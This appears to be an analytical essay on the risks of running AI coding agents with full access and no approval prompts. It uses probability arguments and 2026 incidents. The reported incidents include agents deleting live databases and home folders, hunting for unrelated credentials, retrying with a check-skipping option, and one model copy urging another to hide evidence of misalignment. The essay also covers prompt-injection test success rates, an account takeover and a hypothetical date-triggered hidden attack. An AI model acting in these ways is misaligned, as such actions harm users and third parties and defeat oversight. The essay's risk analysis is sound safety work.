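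The comparison with an average user also obscures the few careful users. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that automatic review missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which are harmful steps an agent takes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. Anthropic wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had approved every action carefully. That may still be true, though the August study suggests that such users are rare.

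### Lost vigilance or better-placed vigilance

People who approve actions automatically may still be supervising the agent. Experienced users of Claude Code do this more than beginners, but Anthropic found that they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work that follows one instruction. Experienced users may be letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of checking every step as beginners do. Anthropic therefore advised governments against requiring human approval for every action, which it thought would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

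Users also push back when a question seems worth answering. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and people usually have opinions about that. The gap overstates the difference in attention, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a better one, but it does show that people still read some of what an agent shows them.

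Some developers want more of this kind of supervision. Vaughan's *Hedwig and the Case for Dynamic Autonomy* describes a survey of 21 senior engineers. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones to approving everything or nothing, and only two wanted the agent to stop just for risky actions.

These are sensible ways to supervise the quality of an agent's work, but they are less suited to stopping a rare destructive command. When Anthropic sorted the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The developers who responded to Wu and colleagues were also more likely to step in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Anthropic noted that experienced users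 may interrupt more often because they attempt harder tasks.

An approval prompt appears before the agent acts, but a user who is watching the agent usually notices a mistake after it has begun. The user can still stop a bad redesign of a web page, but probably not a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

The way people and agents divide work makes this worse. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When the user seemed to be an expert, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for a novice. Many of the decisions that could do damage, such as which command to run or which password to use, are about how to do the task. Experienced users now focus on the plan and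 leave most of these choices to the agent.

Anthropic goes further in its other objection and suggests that people are too cautious, because models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". In late 2025 and early 2026, half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, and 99.9% lasted less than about 45 minutes. Anthropic compared this with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

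The two times measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledged, because an agent may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours. A more serious problem is that the overhang concerns ability. A model that can finish a long task may still delete the wrong folder along the way, and a 50% success rate doesn't measure what happens when it fails. How long an agent works and how much it can access are also separate choices, so people may well give agents too little time and too much access. An agent with full access can cause a disaster in its first minute, while another can work all night inside a sandbox that protects the rest of the computer.

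This distinction also makes some apparent carelessness look reasonable. Several of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to prompts because they ran the agent in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in one. If prompts catch as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's study suggests, a user who turns them off but keeps the sandbox loses little protection.

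Codex allows that, but a step that needs the network, such as downloading the charting library, then fails. Until OpenAI introduced automatic review in April 2026, a user who wanted the job done without interruptions had to write an exception for that step in advance or turn on full access. Trębacz and colleagues list switching to full access first among the risks of frustration with prompts.

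## Why a good record says little about rare disasters

Altman's second premise is that an agent's failures are rare but may be catastrophic, so users' experience keeps reassuring them that they were right to give it full access. Probability theory supports his view that this experience proves little. People may still be right to drop approval prompts, because checking takes effort and a person who checks badly may gain almost nothing from it.

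### What a clean record rules out

Altman gave no failure rate, so any calculation needs illustrative numbers. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions on each of 250 working days, or 75,000 a year, and each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. If p is that chance, a single action avoids disaster with probability 1 − p. N actions all avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

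| Period (illustrative) | Actions | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 100 | 0.1% |
| One month | 6,250 | 6% |
| One year | 75,000 | 53% |
| Three years | 225,000 | 89% |

This user will probably have a quiet first month, and will more likely than not have a disaster within the year.

A real user does not know p and has to estimate it from the record. One standard method is to find the failure rate at which n actions without a failure would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, and the true rate is below that figure at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

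By this rule, 100 clean actions in two hours exclude only failure rates above about 3%. An agent that caused a disaster once in every 50 actions on average would have about a 13% chance of completing 100 actions without one. Excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean actions, or four years at the assumed pace.

Nobody seriously thought that Codex wrecked a computer in 3% of its actions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to this kind of upper limit because it leaves out everything else a person knows, and because a deliberately cautious figure can distort later decisions. A sensible user would combine the clean record with other evidence, such as test results and other people's experience.

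But Altman's record was only two hours long when he made his decision, and two hours add very little to that evidence. If the failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million actions, the chance of 100 clean actions is 99% at the higher rate and 99.99% at the lower one, so a clean afternoon gives almost no reason to prefer either. A clean year would be strong evidence for the lower rate, because at the higher rate it would happen less than once in a thousand times. Long records are therefore good evidence against moderately rare failures.

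At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a company with a million such users would see about 750,000 disasters a year, yet about 470,000 of those users could truthfully report a year without one. People would notice hundreds of thousands of major losses, so the true rate of the worst failures is presumably much lower. At 1 in 10 million, each user would expect to wait 133 years for a disaster and could reasonably feel safe, but a million users would still have about 20 a day.

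### Learning from experience

People who know a risk only from experience tend to act as if it were smaller than it is. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between gambles. Half read the odds. The others pressed two buttons as often as they liked to find out what each one paid, then chose one to play for real money.

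One of these choices resembles the decision about approval prompts. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, and the gamble was slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who had learned from the buttons. In the second group, 12 students had seen the large loss less than 10% of the time, and all of them gambled. Six of the other 13 did.

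Small samples were part of the reason. The median student pressed the buttons only about 15 times before choosing, and in a short series most people see a rare event less often than its probability would suggest. Recent results also had more influence than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Someone who lost a file to a coding agent in spring may therefore give the loss little weight by autumn, after months without trouble.

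The rarest event in the experiment had a probability of 2.5%, far higher than that of an agent disaster. The students pressing buttons also weren't told the odds, while Altman knew about the danger before he started. In later experiments closer to his situation, people knew the odds and then chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended at first to accept the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, most preferred the gamble.

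Psychologists disagree about why people who learn from experience seem to underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar attribute this to sampling error, meaning that people who have never seen the large loss lack information and may be correctly weighing what they have seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), who describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is not the whole explanation. If it were, companies could correct the problem by publishing AI agents' failure rates from millions of sessions, but such figures would help less if people also discount rare events they know about.

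### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

NASA had warning signs before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, even though the design called for no damage at all. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the case to develop the idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation gradually come to treat departures from a safety standard as normal.

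Diane Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the damage did not alarm the engineers. After a flight with damaged seals, the next flight often had less damage or none, which persuaded them they had fixed the problem. They dismissed the worst cases as too unusual to recur, and when damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that flying was safe, and deadlines discouraged a long investigation. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

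Before the Challenger accident, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The flight record could not show which estimate was right, because even at the engineers' rate there was a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss.

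Feynman thought the eroded seals were better evidence than the count of successful flights. They were near failures, which he argued should turn up before a disaster if the risk is substantial. Similarly, a user learns more from seeing an agent try to open a password file it does not need than from a hundred uneventful sessions. The user is less likely to notice this warning when the agent has full access, because the action succeeds, whereas in a sandbox a forbidden action fails or produces a prompt.

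The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the blog Embrace The Red. He argued that companies were letting agents take serious actions based on unreliable model output and skipping human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they had mistaken the absence of a successful attack for security. He attributed this drift to temporary shortcuts, encouraged by competition, that become standard until nobody remembers why the old safeguards existed.

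Willison (2025) recommended the essay on 10 December. Three weeks later he applied it to himself in *2025*, his review of the year, writing that he ran agents in YOLO mode "all the time" although he was well aware of the risks. "It hasn't burned me yet," he added, and said that this was the problem. In January, less than three weeks before Altman's town hall, he predicted on a podcast that coding agents would have their own "Challenger disaster" within a year. *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) says the worst version would be a worm that used prompt injection to spread through the software packages its victims maintained.

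He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that it had not happened. Those failed forecasts are a problem for the argument, which is as hard to disprove as Altman's warning. Months without such an attack are evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

The comparison with NASA also fits some cases better than others. The engineers Diane Vaughan studied believed they had followed the rules and that the shuttle was safe to fly. A developer who types a flag containing the word "dangerously" knows he is departing from recommended practice, as Willison and Altman did. The companies Rehberger describes are more like NASA, because an organisation can turn an exception into a default that later users and employees never think to question.

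### When it makes sense to stop checking

A user may misjudge the risk and still be right to switch off the prompts. Suppose a disaster costs $50,000 and each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one. The average loss is 50 cents per action. If the user's time is worth $100 an hour, a five-second check costs about 14 cents. Whether the check is worth making depends on what share of dangerous actions the user catches.

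| Illustrative case | Average loss prevented per check | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 loss, perfect check | $0.50 | $0.14 | $0.36 gained |
| $50,000 loss, check that catches 13.6% | $0.07 | $0.14 | $0.07 lost |
| $1,000 loss, perfect check | $0.01 | $0.14 | $0.13 lost |

Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A user who refused the same share would spend 104 hours a year on checks, worth about $10,400, to prevent about $5,100 of losses. With these inputs, checking breaks even when the user catches 28% of dangerous actions. The people in Yan's experiment, who read plain descriptions, refused about 60% of the actions that went too far. At that rate, checking would prevent losses worth much more than the time spent.

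The calculation assumes a prompt before every action, but Codex's default settings produce far fewer. In the OpenAI example that Trębacz and colleagues gave, only 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the sandbox. If all the danger lay in those 720, the average loss at stake in each prompt would be about $6.94. A user who caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions would then prevent an average of 94 cents in losses with each 14-cent check. This is a good argument for prompting users less often instead of never prompting them. But if each interruption takes a full minute because the user has turned to other work, each check costs $1.67, which is more than the 94 cents it saves.

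The sum gives much less reason to remove the sandbox, which takes none of the user's attention while the agent stays within its limits.

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar case about ordinary computer security, long before coding agents existed. He argued that people who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible economic choice. Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, a precaution that everyone must take should use no more than about one second per person per day.

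By that standard, much familiar advice failed badly. About 0.37% of users a year fell for phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. If each victim needed ten hours to recover, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year to phishing. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Herley also found no evidence that a browser's warning about a website's security certificate had ever saved anyone from harm. He argued that experts describe the worst case while users care about what usually happens, and he thought users often understood the actual risk better than experts did.

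Approval prompts are much like those warnings, since nearly all of them concern harmless actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an explanation for automatic approval that is similar to Herley's reasoning: users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Herley's confidence in users' judgement is harder to apply to agents. Phishing had enough victims for researchers to estimate the rate, and their losses were fairly modest. If most of the average loss from agents comes from a few enormous failures, hardly any users will have experienced one, and Hertwig and colleagues give good reason to expect the rest to underestimate the danger. A well-informed user might ignore the prompts, but so would a user misled by a lucky record, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether a user has judged the risk correctly. Herley stressed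 that security researchers lacked data on how often attacks succeed, and noted that his paper was not an encouragement to ignore advice.

A better way to justify full access is to limit what the agent can destroy. Willison says that coding agents on a company's cloud servers can run in YOLO mode by default because "there's no personal computer to damage". If the worst outcome is that the user spends an hour rebuilding a disposable machine, a disaster costs $100. At the same illustrative failure rate, the average loss is a tenth of a cent per action, so even a perfect check would waste time.

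This holds only if the machine really is disposable. An agent can do as much damage from a cloud computer that stores the password to a company's customer database as from a laptop with the same password. Deleting the machine afterwards will not recover data the agent has sent elsewhere.

### Losses to other people

A user deciding whether to check an agent's actions may count only his own losses. Suppose the agent causes $50,000 of damage once in every 100,000 actions, on average, and the user bears $5,000 of it. His average loss is 5 cents per action, while the total loss to everyone is 50 cents. A perfect check that costs 14 cents per action would save 50 cents overall, but it would cost the user more than it saved him. A selfish user would make the check only if he bore at least 28% of the damage.

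Agents can harm people who had no part in the decision to run them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. Herley's examples also involved losses to others, since American banks usually refunded customers whose accounts had been robbed. Customers could therefore rationally be careless, but the banks had a strong reason to prevent fraud. When a developer's agent leaks the data of another company's customers, the person who chose the settings may never learn of the damage.

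### Losses that cannot be undone

Averages are a poor guide for someone who could not recover from a disaster. With the illustrative figures, a person who abandons a 13.6% check saves about $5,300 a year on average but raises the chance of at least one $50,000 disaster that year from 48% to 53%. A large company might accept that exchange because it can spread its losses over many projects. A freelancer whom one disaster would bankrupt should find both probabilities intolerable and look for a way to reduce the loss.

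Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work. Willison said on the Oxide and Friends podcast in January that this is why coding agents work so well, and that everything goes wrong when people use agents for things they cannot undo. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a file system that lets an agent reverse its own changes. The agent reversed at least one change in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and three of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm.

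The difference probably overstates what the undo function achieved, since an agent that reverses a change may already have recognised its mistake. About a third of all the dangerous runs still ended in harm. Somebody has to notice the damage before anyone can repair it. A file system also cannot recall an email, a payment or a stolen password, so it protects users much less once their agents move from code to correspondence and banking.

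### Failure rates that change

These calculations all assume that p is the same for every action, but in practice it depends on the task. Suppose that a user has built up four years of clean actions on small websites, 300,000 in total, and then asks the agent to reorganise a company's live database. If the chance of disaster there is, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 per action, a day of 300 actions carries a 26% risk. The earlier record, though accurate, doesn't measure that risk because it comes from different work.

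Models also change, often for the better, so an older version's record may overstate the danger of a new one. But the user cannot tell from old sessions whether the new version has new faults.

A good record is an especially poor guide to the risk of attack, because attackers choose when and where to act. Once someone finds wording that deceives an agent, the agent may fail almost every time it reads a page containing that wording, and the attacker can put the page where many agents will read it. Rehberger warned that the same attack often works on different companies' models. He also imagined an attack hidden inside a model that would activate only on certain days, so every user would have a perfect record until the first of those days.

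## What has gone wrong when agents had broad access

Agents with broad access to users' computers and accounts have wiped entire drives and deleted live company databases. Reports of such incidents appeared every few months during 2026 and involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the lost data was recovered from backups, but a few people lost their files for good. In the best-documented cases, the damage was limited to one company and its customers.

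### Four causes of dangerous actions

When Anthropic introduced automatic review in March 2026, it listed four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

1. Overeager action: the agent understands the user's goal but takes a step that the user would not have approved.
2. Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared database for a test copy.
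3. Prompt injection: hidden instructions turn the agent from the user's task to an attacker's.
4. Misalignment: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has published examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials that might work. When a software release failed a preliminary check, a third agent tried again with an option that skips the check. These overeager agents understood what their commands did but went beyond what the user had allowed.

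When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", it searched the jobs running on a shared group of computers, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have been a colleague's. This was closer to an honest mistake, and clearer labels might have prevented it, but they would do little to stop an agent from using a password it knows belongs to another task.

Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, but OpenAI uses the word more broadly. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, counts as misaligned some behaviour that Anthropic would call overeager, such as deleting data when the user would strongly object. The report found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did such things more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

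In one of the card's examples, from inside OpenAI, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one) numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them and targeted numbers 5, 6 and 7 instead, according to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (鹭羽, 2026). It shut down the programs running there and forcibly deleted working files until the user objected. By then, one machine may have lost work that nobody had saved elsewhere.

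OpenAI has also reported cases in which one copy of a model tried to get another to hide evidence of misalignment, which is harder to explain as excessive helpfulness. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to classify without knowing why they did it, because an agent may break into another company's systems while pursuing exactly the task it was given.

### A live database deleted in nine seconds

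On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, another company's coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had been doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It found that some login details did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but it gave access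 to everything in the Railway account. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation.

This was an overeager action, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It also seems to have been an honest mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Crane calls this reply a confession, but a model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action.

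Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to be lost too. PocketOS's newest other usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

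Railway later recovered all of the deleted data, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account of the incident. Railway keeps extra copies off site in case of fires or equipment failures, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that route, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

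PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, and Cursor's standing instructions contained similar ones, but the agent broke them. A sandbox that blocked the network would have stopped the request from reaching Railway. An approval prompt would have helped only if somebody had read it and recognised that the command would delete live data.

A narrower token would have protected the data even if nobody was watching. Crane says Railway did not offer one, while Abdelwahab says it did but the sign-up process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. On either account, a customer who followed the obvious route got a token that could delete all of the business's data. The 48-hour delay would also have prevented most of the harm, without requiring a better model or a more attentive user.

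### Wiped folders and drives

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, three developers said publicly that the Sol version had deleted their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes all three. The table adds one earlier report and two later ones. The March case comes from a post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Campbell (2026) reposted the August case on the social network Mastodon, and lasertiger reported the November case to OpenAI in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. All six are the users' own accounts.

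| Month in 2026 | Model | What the user wanted | What the user lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | Delete unneeded files in a project | About 700 GB from the computer's main drive | None when the user posted |
| July (Matt Shumer) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Clean up files | Nearly everything on a Mac | None |
| July (Joey Kudish) | GPT-5.6 Sol | A task that the agent had already finished | Files in the home folder | Restored from backups |
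| July (Bruno Lemos) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Create sample data for testing an app | A live database | Had a backup one hour old |
| August | Claude Fable | Build a sandbox | The home folder | None when the user posted |
| November | GPT-6 Sol | Reboot a server | System software and running applications | Unknown; the user put the cost above $10,000 |

OpenAI investigated the July reports. Willison (2026) quotes its engineering lead for Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, as saying that the deletions most often happened when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor automatic review was in place. He traced them to `$HOME`, a setting that programs use to find the user's home folder. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Programs commonly delete temporary folders after use, so the agent was attempting a routine cleanup.

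The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI had found only "a handful" of cases. The company said such deletions should not happen even with full access, and promised extra safeguards and clearer advice about safer settings. The article also says that telling the model to be especially persistent made its destructive behaviour worse. Agents need persistence to finish long jobs without help, so developers cannot simply train it away.

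The explanation fits the wiped home folders better than it fits Lemos's database. Lemos wanted a small set of sample data to use on his own computer. According to 鹭羽, the agent produced it, ran some tests and then began clearing data without permission. eWeek quotes the agent's message that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check how the parts of a program work together, and they can empty a database. If the agent had held only the password to a test database, Lemos would have lost almost nothing from the same mistake.

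Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, an article on his blog about Codex, that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion involved full access and that none happened with the sandbox or approval prompts on. This strongly supports leaving the sandbox on. However, his claim goes slightly further than that of Sottiaux, who said "most commonly", and public complaints are an incomplete record of what happened.

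The evidence from Windows is less reassuring. In the March case, the user had asked Codex to delete files only in the project folder, and noticed the problem when it began trying to delete files it had no permission to remove. It is unclear whether the sandbox was on. At least one other Windows user blamed the sandbox and sent OpenAI a claim for compensation under Australian consumer law. Even with the sandbox on, Windows users may not always have been protected, because of the sandbox flaw that OpenAI fixed in version 0.150.0.

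Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that was supposed to remove temporary folders left by Python programs but erased the user's whole drive because of one misplaced backslash. Even a programmer who read the script before approving it could easily have missed the error, because catching it takes more care than almost anyone gives an approval prompt. A working sandbox would have kept the deletion inside the project even if nobody spotted the error.

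In the August case, Claude was building a sandbox for the user and tested it by issuing a command to delete the real home folder. The sandbox did not work. "It's all gone," the user wrote in the post that Campbell shared. A test on a folder of worthless files would have revealed the same fault. If the user was running Claude Code, either its built-in check for home folder deletions missed the command, or somebody approved the command or turned the check off.

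The only source for the November report is a user called lasertiger, who was running Codex on a Linux server rented from Amazon. lasertiger says that a request for a reboot ended with damage to systemd, the software that starts and manages other programs. An agent in a working sandbox could hardly have done this. The reboot also did not require such broad access, because an administrator can create an account that can only restart a server.

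### A test of prompt injection

None of those losses involved an attacker. For prompt injection there is a controlled test, which Anthropic commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs and published in August. The testers used the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were available on 17 July. They wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent came across hidden instructions during its work, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic gives these success rates:

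| Agent and model | No prompts and no automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The Codex percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks in 720 attempts without automatic review and 42 in 720 with it, a reduction of about two-thirds. The choice of model made a larger difference, as Anthropic's models with permissions bypassed resisted these attacks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with automatic review. If the 0.09% average covers the three models Anthropic names (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

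The zero does not rule out a low success rate. By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success would exclude only success rates above about 0.4%. These attempts were not independent, because the test repeated each of 72 scenarios ten times. If repetitions of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. A real attacker can also keep rewriting the hidden text until an agent obeys it.

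Anthropic sponsored the test and sells one of the two products, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat it. Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand, and it developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model that was not part of the comparison. That choice does not obviously favour either company. But both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that involved a browser. Anthropic also acknowledged that OpenAI had updated its automatic review shortly before the results came out and that the new version might score differently.

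The rates measure how often an agent obeyed a hostile instruction after encountering one, not how often users' agents encounter them. An agent that opens only its user's own files may never encounter an attack, while one that reads the open web or emails from strangers gives attackers many more chances. An attack success rate of 19% would be alarming for an agent used in the second way.

### An intruder inherits the agent's access

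Attackers do not have to deceive an agent if they can take over the account that controls it. In July, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron did this to OpenAI with help from Anthropic's models. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how they used flaws in OpenAI's community forum and sign-in system to take control of employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub, and the researchers used that connection to submit a single harmless change for review.

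The researchers got from the first flaw to the code repository in less than 72 hours. They then stopped and reported the problem, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. The researchers wrote that their possible access was "huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails", since people connect many services to Codex and ChatGPT. It is unknown how much of that access a criminal could have used.

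The case falls outside Anthropic's four causes because Codex did what whoever controlled the account asked. Approval prompts would not have helped, since the intruder would have answered them. A sandbox on the employee's laptop would not have helped either, because the intruder reached the code through an online service. Of these protections, only a limit on what the account can reach still applies after an attacker takes it over.

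Such limits are hard to set when a company keeps most of its code in one place. OpenAI uses a monorepo, a single repository for many projects' code, which helps an agent see how the parts fit together. GitHub can restrict an agent to chosen repositories and make its credentials expire after an hour, but it cannot limit read access to particular folders within a repository. It can also require a colleague to approve a change before it takes effect, which would stop an intruder from quietly altering the product but not from copying the code.

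Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start "with the credential" rather than the agent, by finding out whose identity each agent uses and what that identity can read or change. An agent that uses an employee's login can usually access everything the employee can, most of which is unrelated to its task.

### How severe the losses were

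Anthropic graded the harm in real Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A mistake that the user can fully reverse, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code, scores 10. PocketOS and Lemos each lost a live database, which would score about 7 or somewhat higher before recovery. The Hacktron researchers took nothing, but an attacker in their position might have caused harm near 10.

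The scale works less well for private losses. The user in the March case lost years of files and possibly college work, and Shumer lost nearly everything on his Mac. No company failed and no customer noticed, but losing the only copy of a dissertation or a family's photographs may be worse for the owner than a weekend of disruption is for a company.

Recovery depended mostly on having a copy somewhere the agent had not reached. Kudish had backups, and Lemos, partly by luck, had made one by hand an hour earlier. PocketOS got its data back because of copies that Crane did not know he could count on. It mattered less whether the model noticed its mistake. Shumer's agent reported that it had found and stopped the process deleting his files, but most of them were already gone.

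Users bore most of these losses. PocketOS is the main exception, because some of the harm fell on car-rental firms and their customers, none of whom had chosen to run an agent. The firms had a day of disrupted business and temporarily lost three months of records. If Railway had not recovered the data, the loss could have ruined PocketOS and seriously harmed the firms that depended on it.

Near misses suggest that larger companies could suffer much larger losses. Anthropic says one of its agents tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of specialised AI chips. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Automatic review blocked both actions. Anthropic picked these examples to promote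 that review, but they also show that its agents attempted very damaging actions during real work.

Altman's statement that failures happen at a low rate is plausible, but no reliable figure supports it. OpenAI's "handful" of deletions came from an unknown number of sessions with full access, and companies have little reason to publicise their own accidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records the July deletions as one incident. An AI system wrote the entry from news reports, so it shows that the story attracted attention but not how often such deletions occur.

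A few individuals suffered losses that could fairly be called catastrophic, and PocketOS nearly did. The cases were not catastrophic for society, because each victim's loss was mostly separate from the others'. The July deletions came closest to a shared failure, because one model's fault appeared on several people's computers within days of the model's release. But the fault affected few people, and OpenAI could name the setting that most of them should have avoided.

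## Faults that stay hidden for weeks or months

Altman's third premise treats two kinds of fault as one. An agent may write a security hole into a product without anybody noticing, or a misaligned model may behave normally while pursuing its own aims. A careful reader can find a security hole in the code, and closing it ends the problem. Because misalignment is in the model itself, it can affect any task and may leave nothing unusual in the code.

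Approval prompts are a poor defence against both because they show one action at a time. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a real application in which an agent wrote a check that rejected requests without a valid key. The agent applied the check to a new part of the program but left 11 older entry points open. A user who read that edit in an approval prompt would have seen a security improvement, and no prompt would have appeared for the older entry points because the agent proposed no edit to them. A misaligned model could likewise spread its work over many steps that each look reasonable alone.

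### Code that nobody reads

The OpenAI developer who posts on X as "roon" expects companies to stop reading their own code. Asked how much of his coding AI does, he wrote "100%, I don't write code anymore" (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). That was unusual in January even at an AI company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the figure there was between 70% and 90%.

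roon predicted that many developers would soon admit they no longer fully understand the code they submit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*. In The Decoder's account of the town hall, he assumes that companies will lose control of their codebases. He expected failures that are harder to debug than usual but thought people would fix them in the end. That is less likely with a security hole, which may cause no visible failure.

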